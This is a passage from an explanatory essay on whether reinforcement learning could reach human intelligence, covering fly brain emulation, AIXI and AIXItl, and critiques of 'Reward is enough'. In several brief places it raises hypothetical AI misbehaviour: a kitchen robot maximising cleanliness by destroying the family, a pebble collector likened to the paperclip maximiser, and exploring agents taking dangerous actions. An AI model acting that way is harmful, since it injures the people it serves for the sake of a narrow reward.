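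$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\, e_i\, s_j$$

at each step. Here $s_j$ is the number of spikes from the output neuron in that step, $e_i$ is a fading record of the Kenyon cell's recent spikes, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The program applies the total change at the end of the episode. Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the odour source. After training none did, because the valence had fallen from 1.41 to −0.33 and the turning rule now steered them away.

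A control experiment showed that the simulated flies had not yet learned to link the odour with punishment. When Minnick and colleagues gave the punishment signal without the odour, the valence fell almost as far and the flies avoided the odour just the same. About two-thirds of the simulated Kenyon cells fired without any odour, so the rule weakened their connections regardless. In real flies, only 5–10% of Kenyon cells respond to any one odour. After the group reduced one class of synapses to 15% of its strength, far fewer cells fired without an odour, and punishment caused avoidance only if it came with the odour. A plausible learning rule can therefore produce the wrong behaviour if the network around it is inaccurate.

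This rule lets the simulated fly learn from punishment, but it only weakens connections, so the fly could not learn to approach the odour again. Unlike temporal-difference learning, the rule also works the same way whether or not the fly expected the punishment. A replica that learned as a fly does would need rules for every kind of connection that changes. Zanichelli and colleagues count full plasticity, including the growth and loss of connections, among the requirements for even a minimal brain emulation, and none of these fly models meets that requirement.

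The replica would also have to produce its own rewards. Minnick and colleagues activated the punishment signal themselves, and suggest that the network's dopamine neurons could supply it in future. The map includes these neurons and their inputs, but the simulation would have to make them respond correctly to food, injury and anything else that matters to a fly.

Finally, to copy a newborn's learning system, researchers would have to know how the brain grows and changes, and then give the replica suitable experiences. A connectome shows a brain at one moment, with the effects of growth and experience mixed together. A fly's brain grows from about 10,000 neurons in the larva to some 140,000 in the adult, so a map of the adult does not show what the animal started with. Individual flies also differ, and *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* reports that the most common type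 of cell in the mushroom body is almost twice as numerous in FlyWire as in an earlier map of another fly.

Engineers can avoid these problems by using the map as the architecture of an artificial network and training it with a standard algorithm. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller of this kind, which learned to move a simulated fly's body. Because the controller's way of learning was not copied from a fly, its success is little evidence about whether copying an animal yields a reinforcement learning algorithm.

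### From a fly to a human

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 620,000 times as many as FlyWire. Usual estimates give it at least 100 trillion synapses, nearly two million times as many as FlyWire records between its neurons. The images needed for a complete map, at a resolution of about 10 nanometres, would grow even faster:

| Brain | Neurons | Image data |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 80 terabytes |
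| Mouse | 70 million | 1 million terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |

In Zanichelli and colleagues' list, the largest dense map of mammalian brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a whole fly brain, and 523 million synapses. Researchers also imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly a millionth of the human brain, but fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its approximately 16,000 cells.

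Correcting the tracing has been the largest expense. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that a mouse map would cost \$200–300 million for imaging and \$7–21 billion for corrections. That is at least \$100 per neuron, and at \$100 each a human map would cost \$8.6 trillion. Better software is quickly reducing the cost. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that it will fall towards \$1 per neuron by 2030 and gives budget thresholds of \$1 billion for a mouse map and \$100 billion for a human one.

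Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take 15–30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At the same rate, a human brain would need 1.3–2.6 petabytes, the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips. Human neurons may well need more. Researchers have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters, but they had no map of a human brain to base them on.

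Recordings of brain activity, which show how neurons behave, are much scarcer. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. In mice, the record was about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. Physical limits may prevent such recordings of a whole human brain, so researchers hope to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could be built within the decade for a few hundred million dollars each. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

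The \$100 billion would pay for a map of one person's connections. For the replica to learn from reward, researchers would still have to find out how those connections change.

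## AIXItl, a reinforcement learning agent that searches all short programs

Emulating a brain requires measurements that nobody can make yet. In principle, a computer could instead try every program up to a certain length. If one of them replicated a person, the search would include it even if nobody knew how it worked. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter used this principle to design a reinforcement learning agent called AIXItl, and proved a theorem about it that is the closest thing to a proof of the replication argument. AIXItl is a limited version of AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run.

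### AIXI

AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment, and deals with this by considering every environment that a program could simulate. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats an environment as a program $q$ that takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. AIXI gives each program the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. It ignores programs that contradict the history so far, and chooses the action

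$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V_t^{pq}$$

Here $p$ is any policy that fits the history and chooses $a$ now, $q$ is any environment program that fits the history, and $V_t^{pq}$ is the total reward $p$ would collect in $q$ from now on. AIXI takes the first action of the policy with the highest weighted average of future reward. Hutter adds up the rewards over a fixed lifetime, while later versions such as the one in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) also discount them.

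Suppose only two environment programs were left for the houseplant. In one, 12 bits long, a heavy dose of fertiliser makes the plant flower for three days and then kills it. In the other, 10 bits long, the same dose makes it flower for ever. (Real programs would be much longer, but only the difference in length matters.) The shorter program gets four times the weight, or 80% of the total. With a discount factor of 0.9, steady watering is worth 10 in both environments. Fertilising is worth 5.42 in the first and 20 in the second, which averages $0.2 \times 5.42 + 0.8 \times 20 = 17.1$, so AIXI fertilises. If the first program is correct, AIXI drops the second only when the plant dies.

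AIXI's environments need not be ergodic or stay the same over time, so they include the complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith describe if a program can simulate those systems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, say the same of environments that contain living, intelligent beings. They also say that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with AIXI's weights, although other agents do better in particular environments.

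Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this average into a measure of intelligence. They collected experts' informal definitions and extracted their common core, roughly an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

where $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's expected return there, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

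No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to work out which of infinitely many programs fit the history, and some of those programs run forever without producing the next observation. An algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but Hutter points out that this would take extremely long and that nobody could ever be sure the guesses had settled. AIXI is therefore a mathematical definition rather than an algorithm, so it cannot be the algorithm that must exist according to the replication argument.

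### How AIXItl chooses an action

AIXItl considers only candidate programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps to choose each action, and it gets its name from these two limits. Each candidate reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it would collect from then on.

AIXItl admits a candidate only if there is a proof that its estimate never exceeds its true value, whatever the history. Otherwise, the candidate with the most inflated estimate would always win. The true value is the candidate's expected future reward over all environments, weighted as in AIXI. No program can compute this value exactly, but a program can approach it from below by simulating more and more environments and adding up the rewards.

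Hutter sets out the algorithm in nine steps, which come down to five:

1. Go through every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its own value. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history. If one gives no answer within $t$ steps, set its estimate to 0 and its action to an arbitrary one.
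4. Take the action of the program with the highest estimate.
5. Add the action and the resulting observation and reward to the history, then go back to step 3.

The theorem is that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as any program within the two limits that has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits. There can be about $2^l$ candidates, so the computing time per action is of order $t \times 2^l$.

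"Effectively" means that after every possible history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as the other program's. An agent with higher estimates can still collect less reward. Suppose candidate A would earn 10 and its estimate today is 10, but tomorrow its estimate falls to 0 because it cannot compute a better one in time. If candidate B's estimate tomorrow is 1, AIXItl switches to B and may earn only 1, even though AIXItl's estimate was never lower than A's. The theorem is a good guide to reward only if the candidates' estimates stay close to their true values.

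### A replica among the candidates

Suppose a replica of a person fits within $l$ bits and $t$ steps per action. If it also outputs provably sound estimates of its future reward, it is one of AIXItl's candidates, and AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as the replica. Hutter similarly concludes that if some Turing machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, within the same time up to an "(unfortunately very large) constant factor".

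This version of the argument needs only the second premise, that an algorithm can replicate human cognition, because AIXItl is a reinforcement learning agent by design, whether or not people are. The argument also avoids the circularity of the matching reward, which only someone who already has a replica can compute. Engineers setting up AIXItl would need only upper limits on the replica's length and running time, and on the length of the proof.

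AIXItl counts as a reward learner because past rewards are part of the history and affect which action it takes. But its intelligence need not come from those rewards, since the program it selects could be a copy of an adult human. The underlying theory doesn't require reward either, because *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to other utility functions.

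The requirement of a provable estimate excludes most of the replicas one might hope to build. A copy of someone's brain would produce actions but no such estimates. Engineers could attach an estimate of 0, which is always sound if rewards are never negative, but AIXItl would then prefer any candidate with a higher estimate. Hutter concedes that some programs may act well but need unreasonably long to justify their actions. He doubts that a complex program could make good choices without some process of justification, but admits that this process might not yield a usable estimate of reward. People often use skills without being able to justify them in this way. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to prove anything about how long they will do so.

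Engineers could try attaching a calculator that simulates the replica in various environments and adds up the weighted rewards. Its estimates would be sound because of how it adds up rewards, so the proof would not need to analyse the brain. But before every action, the calculator would have to find environments that reproduce everything the replica has seen and heard so far, and simulate the replica in each one. In any reasonable time it would cover very few, so its estimate would probably be far too low. The theorem therefore applies to a person who can also forecast their own future reward with mathematical certainty, which no real person can do.

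Hutter mentions two further gaps. Some sound estimates may have no proof, or only a very long one. A candidate must also be able to take over from whichever program was acting before it. A good chess player, for example, may do badly when continuing someone else's game.

### The cost of the search

Every extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. A computer that tested a billion programs per second would need about 37 years to test all those of 60 bits, which is less than eight characters of ordinary text. AIXItl would have to repeat this for every action. Longer programs are hopeless:

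| What the program has room for | Length in bits | Factor $2^l$ |
|---|---|---|
| About 125 characters of text | 1,000 | $10^{301}$ |
| Turing's estimate of the storage needed for the imitation game | 1 billion | $10^{301\text{ million}}$ |
| The human genome | 6.2 billion | $10^{1.9\text{ billion}}$ |
| One bit for each synapse in a human brain | 100 trillion | $10^{30\text{ trillion}}$ |

If each of the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe had tested $10^{20}$ programs per second since the Big Bang, they would have tested about $4 \times 10^{117}$ programs, a negligible fraction of those in the first row.

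The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, and its size is a rough measure of how much information evolution supplies to a newborn. A computer could not run the genome as it stands. In nature, a cell reads the genome and a body grows around the brain, so a replica would need extra code for whatever part of this matters.

The search for proofs takes even more computation, although AIXItl does it only once. It takes about $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$ steps, and Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about. If programs had 1,000 bits and proofs only 2,000, the search would take about $5 \times 10^{608}$ steps before AIXItl could act.

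AIXItl's code, by contrast, would be short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits. A programmer could write it, but nobody could run it with limits large enough for the search to include a program that replicates a person. Hutter argues that he has at least reduced artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions", but those questions are the hard part of the problem.

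Hutter expects that it will almost certainly be very difficult to remove the factor $2^l$ while keeping AIXItl fully general. Methods that need less computation have to exploit regularities in the environment or in the behaviour the agent is supposed to learn. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text is one such method, because it uses limited resources to approximate how AIXI predicts. Adding planning to such a predictor would give something closer to the full AIXI agent. They call these arguments incomplete and say that AIXI's theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

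### Dependence on the programming language

A program's length, and therefore the weight AIXI gives it, depends on the language it is written in. In another language, the houseplant program in which fertiliser kills the plant might take 10 bits and the one in which it is harmless 13. The first program would then have eight times the weight of the second, and fertilising would be worth $\frac{8}{9} \times 5.42 + \frac{1}{9} \times 20 = 7.0$, less than the 10 for watering. AIXI would water the plant for ever and never find out which program was right, because both predict the same results from watering and so their weights would never change.

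A system that only predicts does not have this problem, because it sees what happens next whatever it predicts. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. An agent, however, gets some evidence only if it takes the right action.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad this can get. Let $\pi$ be any computable policy and $\xi$ a weighted mixture of all computable environments. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, but pays nothing for ever once it does anything else. They then combine the two:

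$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$$

This is also a valid mixture of all computable environments, equivalent to choosing a different language. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same observations, so their shares of the total weight stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. AIXI will therefore follow $\pi$ as long as $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$. If $\pi$ predicts every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will do the same, although random guessing would get half of all the digits right.

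An AIXI with one set of weights can therefore score close to the lowest possible intelligence when Legg and Hutter's measure uses another set. If the measure's weights are chosen suitably, an agent that does nothing scores close to the highest. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. They considered allowing only languages that translate easily into a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Leike also constructed weights that prevent AIXItl from taking any action.

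*responses to all criticisms of aixi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that any choice of language contains some knowledge about the world, and that not exploring is reasonable when it seems too risky. Designers could also correct an agent's mistaken expectations by giving it suitable data. This is a fair defence of AIXI, since people are also born with expectations and learn from what others tell them.

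But it does not restore the theorem's relevance to replicas. AIXItl compares estimates averaged over all computable environments, whereas people are competent in the one they live in. A program could have a higher average than the replica and still be useless on Earth. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, but say that restricting the set of environments would introduce strong assumptions of its own.

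### Traps

Hutter describes two environments in which the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and action 1 leads to no reward at any step. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't choose well in both, so no agent can come close to the best possible reward in every environment.

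Traps are an objection to calling AIXI optimal, but they matter less for human-level intelligence, because people cannot avoid unknown traps either. People survive with the help of innate caution and adults who keep them away from danger. Hutter similarly argues that a robot learning in the real world cannot start from scratch, because it may run out of battery and stop for good before it has had a chance to learn to recharge.

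More exploration helps an agent correct mistaken expectations but also leads it into traps. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp whose average shortfall from the best possible value eventually disappears in every computable environment. To do this, it must take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard is also lenient because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent in a trap where every action earns nothing counts as optimal whatever it does.

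The same leniency applies to a stronger result in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), which describes an agent called AIQI. AIQI predicts the return from each possible action using a weighted mixture of predictors, without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but takes a random action a small fraction of the time. This approach resembles much practical reinforcement learning and makes AIQI a reward learner in a more ordinary sense than AIXItl.

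Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually gets within any chosen margin of the best value still available. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee this for margins below a quarter of the reward scale. The proof assumes that one of AIQI's predictors correctly describes the returns from AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on the predictors. The known way to satisfy this assumption uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can query the device. The theorem puts no limit on AIQI's sample complexity, the amount of experience it needs to get within the chosen margin.

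### An agent outside its environment

AIXI affects its environment only through its actions, and nothing in the environment can change how it chooses them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. AIXI cannot consider the possibility that it is part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. Critics worry that a robot running an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer because it failed to predict that this would shut it down.

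Researchers have begun to work on this problem. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* analyses a version called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions along with its observations, and reports positive and negative results. According to Genewein and colleagues, the framework in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lets an agent treat itself as part of its environment and reason about other agents of its own kind.

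The LessWrong post points out that people believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies and still survived, perhaps because evolution gave them pain. Pain could also protect a replica of human cognition. But AIXItl might not choose the replica's actions, because it ranks candidate programs by estimates calculated as if each program will keep running unchanged, whatever happens to the computer.

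## The "Reward is enough" hypothesis and its critics

AIXItl needs far too much computation because it finds an intelligent program by trying every candidate. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, then all at DeepMind, proposed that an agent could instead become intelligent by learning to get more of some ordinary reward in a rich environment. Their proposal does not involve copying a brain, so it could hold for machines even if people do not learn from reward.

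### A hypothesis and a conjecture

Silver and colleagues' reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". The hypothesis explains what abilities are for, and it covers agents that learn nothing, such as animals acting on instinct. They also conjecture that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. If this conjecture is true, they write, it offers a complete pathway to artificial general intelligence.

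| | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replication argument | Some reinforcement learning algorithm has human-level intelligence | People are not reinforcement learning agents, or no program can replicate them |
| Hypothesis | Abilities exist because they help an agent to get reward | An important ability that does not help an agent to get any plausible reward |
| Conjecture | Powerful learners in rich environments become intelligent in practice | Such learners keep failing to become intelligent |

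The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them and remember where they are. It also has to bluff about its hiding places so other animals do not steal from them. Silver and colleagues expect many other rewards, such as avoiding pain, to require much the same abilities.

"Reward is enough" illustrates how little the choice of reward might matter by describing an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. At first it might only have to recognise pebbles and find beaches. To collect more, it would have to understand tides and persuade people to help, and it might end up inventing new technology or running a company.

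The hypothesis risks being true by definition. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that gets a lot of reward, perhaps with algorithms nobody has discovered yet. If getting a lot of reward in some environment requires language, any good agent there has language. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complained that its defenders repeated it instead of offering specific evidence. The charge of vagueness is too harsh, because it could have turned out that simple rewards in natural environments require only a few narrow skills. The complaint about evidence is fairer, because Silver and colleagues' evidence about machines came mostly from games, such as AlphaZero's success at Go and chess, which they admit are far narrower than the environments animals face.

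### From a demanded ability to an acquired one

The conjecture also depends on agents acquiring the abilities that their environment repeatedly requires. Silver and colleagues argue that an agent must eventually do so if it can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward. But one of their own examples shows that an agent may need an ability before it has time to learn it. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion straight away, so it must be born knowing how.

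"Reward is enough" also mentions a nut harvester as something no one would learn to build from recordings of squirrels. A squirrel that minimised its hunger might build one, yet no squirrel has. Silver and colleagues could answer that a squirrel's brain is too small, since they treat limits on memory and computation as part of the problem an agent faces. If so, an agent's abilities depend on its capacity as well as on what its environment demands.

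Even an agent with plenty of capacity may fail. Suppose the pebble collector can pick up 10 pebbles a day on the beach, or spend 100 days building a quarry that then produces 100 a day.

| Discount factor per day | Value of the beach | Value of the quarry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent has no reason to learn quarrying. With 0.999, the best policy is to build the quarry, but the agent may never find that policy. Suppose building it takes 20 correct decisions in a row, each with ten options, and the agent gets no feedback until the first pebble arrives. An agent that guessed would succeed about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which would take about three trillion years at one attempt per second. If it could see after each decision whether it had chosen correctly, it would need at most 200 tries.

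Silver and colleagues know about this problem. They offer no guarantee of sample efficiency and admit that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They reply that an agent can learn from much more than its reward. It can predict what it will observe, use those predictions to plan, and watch what others do. An agent that had watched people run a quarry would not have to guess. This is a good reply, but it means that the agent may learn mostly through prediction and imitation, while reward determines what it does with what it has learned.

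Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success is one reward that drove the evolution of human intelligence, which might support their hypothesis that reward is enough. Samuel Alexander argues in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* that evolution involves no rewards and that nobody can say what the right reward would be. For example, a mutation might make animals more fertile for many generations but also more sensitive to heat, until a heat wave kills all their descendants. This example shows only that a simple count of offspring is a poor measure of fitness. A bigger difficulty for the hypothesis is that it concerns agents that learn from their own experience, whereas evolution selected among vast numbers of organisms over many generations.

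Training by reward may not even produce an agent that tries to get as much reward as possible. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical AI that has learned to deal with rubbish because doing so brought reward. According to the post, this AI would have no reason to press a button that reinforced whatever it had just done, because training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish without giving it any interest in reinforcement itself. The post also argues that if reward always became a learner's goal, people's own learning algorithms could force them to become drug addicts. Similarly, an agent trained to collect pebbles might keep searching beaches and never consider a quarry, because its rewards have reinforced searching beaches.

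### One reward or several

Silver and colleagues assume that the reward is a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that such a reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but deny that it accounts for all of intelligence. Animals need food, water, safety and company, and these needs conflict. Combining them into a weighted sum can rule out some good compromises.

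For example, suppose an animal gets 10 units of food and no water if it stays in the forest, 10 units of water and no food if it stays by the river, and 4 units of each if it moves between them. It needs at least 3 units of each to survive. If food has weight $w$ and water has weight $1-w$, the three policies score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weights make the animal choose the only policy that keeps it alive.

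But a single reward does not have to be a weighted sum. A reward of 1 for surviving would make moving between forest and river the best policy, and Silver and colleagues suggest survival time as a possible reward. Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger argument when they turn to lexicographic preferences, in which no gain in a less important objective can make up for any loss in a more important one. These preferences violate the continuity axiom behind the reward hypothesis, so no single number can represent them in general. But when an agent chooses among a finite number of policies, a large enough weight on the more important objective still gives the right policy the highest total.

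Their evidence from biology is mixed. They point out that pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait, but a single reward could allow for this by depending on both how hungry the animal is and how much pain it is in. They also argue that no known brain chemical or region, dopamine included, provides one overall reward signal. If they are right, people learn from several rewards. This would matter little to the replication argument, because a program that does the same is still learning from reward.

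*Reward Is Not Enough*, a blog post about AI and the brain, uses the example of a bird learning to sing to show why several reward signals might make learning easier. The bird must divide its time between practising and foraging. If its only reward rose with the quality of its song, the birds that most need practice would get the least reward for it. A designer could instead use one signal to improve the song and another to make practice attractive. A single reward for finding a mate would favour both, but it would come too rarely and too late to teach the bird individual notes.

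Vamplew and colleagues expect the reply that an agent with one overall reward could develop internal rewards of its own, since evolution, which they accept has a single objective, produced animals with many drives. They answer that it would be more practical for engineers to build in several objectives from the start. That may be good engineering advice, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) later sketched a compromise in which a neural network combines many measurements into one reward according to what a user wants. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

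Vamplew and colleagues also object that the pebble collector looks very much like the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. This is a serious reason not to build a pebble collector, but it does not suggest that one would lack intelligence, since only a very capable agent could do so much damage.

### Constraints and inventions

In *Reward is not enough*, a paper unrelated to the post about birdsong, Glukhov (2022) argues that reward maximisation is an incomplete framework for intelligence. Silver and colleagues imagined a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness and so learns to talk to people and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it might instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, people would have to supply constraints, which would add some of their own intelligence to the system.

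A robot that worked out how to get rid of the family would still need perception, planning and knowledge of people, so the example does not refute the idea that maximising reward requires intelligence. But it shows that a reward may not require the particular abilities its designer had in mind. If removing children is easier than persuading them, the robot can maximise cleanliness without learning persuasion.

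Glukhov's most original argument is about invention. The simplest way to protect a message from errors is to send it several times. If $f$ is roughly the chance of an error in one transmission, the net benefit of sending it $N$ times is

$$R(N) = -\alpha f^N - \beta N$$

where $\alpha$ is the cost of an uncorrected error and $\beta$ the cost of each transmission. With $f = 0.1$, $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 1$, the benefit is −11 for one transmission, −3 for two and −3.1 for three, so sending the message twice is best. Block codes do much better by adding a short summary to each block of data, from which the receiver can often repair the block. Glukhov argues that optimisation can find the best $N$ but could never come up with block codes, because they are an invention and inventions are human creations.

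The argument holds only for an optimiser that can choose only $N$. AIXItl searches over programs, and some short programs implement block codes. A practical learner might never find them, but that is again a problem of search and sample complexity. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaZero discovered new strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only people invent.

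Glukhov also associates reinforcement learning with reflexes, and says that an intelligent agent can imagine futures that are not in its training data. His objection applies to agents that only repeat what worked before, but some reinforcement learning agents learn a model of their environment and use it to compare plans they have never tried.

Innovators are harder to explain under the hypothesis. Glukhov argues that the typical innovator commits to a project despite being able to expect little or no reward, or even a small loss. A defender can reply that innovators find the work itself rewarding, but this claim needs independent evidence, as does any claim about internal reward.

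### Designing reinforcement learning agents

Alexander tests the conjecture on an ability that Silver and colleagues did not discuss. People design reinforcement learning agents, so a machine with all human abilities should be able to design them too. If reward is enough, there ought to be an environment that teaches an agent to do so. Alexander describes one that repeats these steps:

1. Choose a number $k$ at random.
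2. Ask the agent to use $k$ keystrokes to write a new agent's program and a proof that the program really is an agent, which means that it never gets stuck.
3. Measure how good the new agent is.
4. Pay that score as the reward, or −1 if the program or proof is invalid.

Fixing $k$ in advance prevents the agent from earning quick rewards by repeatedly typing the same simple design. If a design worth 1 took 10 keystrokes and a design worth 2 took 100, the simple one would yield five times as much reward per keystroke. The proof is necessary because of the halting problem. Without it, the environment could stall while testing a program that never halts.

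The difficulty is measuring how good the new agent is. No computer can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence exactly, and a design that scores well on an approximation may do badly elsewhere. Alexander suggested running leading algorithms in such an environment, but doubted that they would design better agents than themselves.

Alexander also argues that demonstrating abilities one at a time would never end. If agents can learn chess, they should also be able to design agents that learn chess, then agents that design such agents, and so on. This objection is weaker against a conjecture, which is what Silver and colleagues offer, than it would be against a proof, because a general claim can be well supported even though some cases remain untested. They could add that the human world already rewards people for designing reinforcement learning agents, so an agent in that world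 would have a reason to learn how. Alexander responds that an agent might earn the same reward some other way. That is possible, but experiments could show how often it happens.

Alexander comes close to the replication argument when asking whether people are reinforcement learning agents. In a "synthetic" sense they are, because a person could sit at a screen and play for points, but this makes them little more than rewarded agents. In an "organic" sense, the world would be the environment, and physical pleasure and pain would be the rewards. Alexander says this seems to make the conjecture trivially true, but doubts that people are literally agents of this kind. One reason is that Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment, and a person's brain is part of the body.

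The conjecture would not follow even if people were biological reinforcement learning agents. Their example would show that such an agent can be intelligent, but the conjecture is that powerful agents in rich environments will become intelligent. People might owe much of their intelligence to innate structure that an artificial agent lacks.

### An environment with people in it

Silver and colleagues do not say which environment would produce intelligence. They accept that friends, teachers, tools and libraries shape the abilities a person develops, but write that the human brain acquires sophisticated abilities "regardless of its specific culture or education". Children become intelligent in many cultures, but this does not show that they would do so without any culture. Critics can therefore argue that reward could produce human-level intelligence only in an environment about as rich as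 the human world, including its culture.

One reply is to let the agent live among people. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience, and that the original hypothesis allows for environments with human interaction and feedback. This saves the hypothesis but makes it less surprising, because an agent that learns by talking to people and reading in libraries gets much of its knowledge from human culture, as language models do in pretraining. The agent would also have to learn at the speed of the real world, a point Silver and Sutton make about drug trials, which nobody can complete overnight.

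The alternative is to put many agents in a simulated world and let them develop a culture. Vamplew and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained by reward developed simple languages that combine reusable parts into complex messages. Glukhov judged in 2022 that similar simulations were still far from what a group of preschool children do easily on a play date. Human culture took many generations to get from the first languages to modern science. Even if simulated agents could repeat this, the conjecture includes no estimate of how much computation it would take.

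### The era of experience

By 2025 Silver and Sutton had a plan for applying reinforcement learning outside games. They acknowledge that earlier agents mastered simulations with precise rewards but did not go on to solve open-ended problems in the real world. Language models handled a much wider range of tasks by learning from human data. Silver and Sutton predict an "era of experience", in which agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over years instead of within single conversations.

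Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the results of the agent's actions. If an expert reads a cake recipe and judges it in advance, the agent can never discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises. It could discover one if someone baked the cake, ate it and reported how it tasted. Users could also report whether they are satisfied, and the system would adjust the reward if it was producing behaviour they didn't want. Silver and Sutton admit that this does not guarantee an agent that does what people want.

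"Welcome to the Era of Experience" concedes that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently. Its case for reward is mainly that imitation cannot take a system beyond human-level intelligence. A system trained on the ideas of a thousand years ago might explain physical events in terms of gods, and would need to test its beliefs against the world to do better. Even the paper's leading example of learning from experience began with human data. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

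Both have since started companies. Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Its name resembles that of OaK (Options and Knowledge), a design Sutton presented in 2025. An OaK agent sets itself subproblems, learns to solve them and uses the solutions to plan, which could provide the intermediate feedback that the pebble collector lacked. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, and that an agent must therefore keep correcting its approximations for as long as it acts.

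Silver left DeepMind and launched Ineffable Intelligence in London in early 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised \$1.1 billion in April at a valuation of \$5 billion, and that it aims to create superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Its investors describe a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge from its own experience. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia Capital promises "No pre-training. No imitation." In *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures expects the system to eventually rediscover language, science and mathematics without relying on human data.

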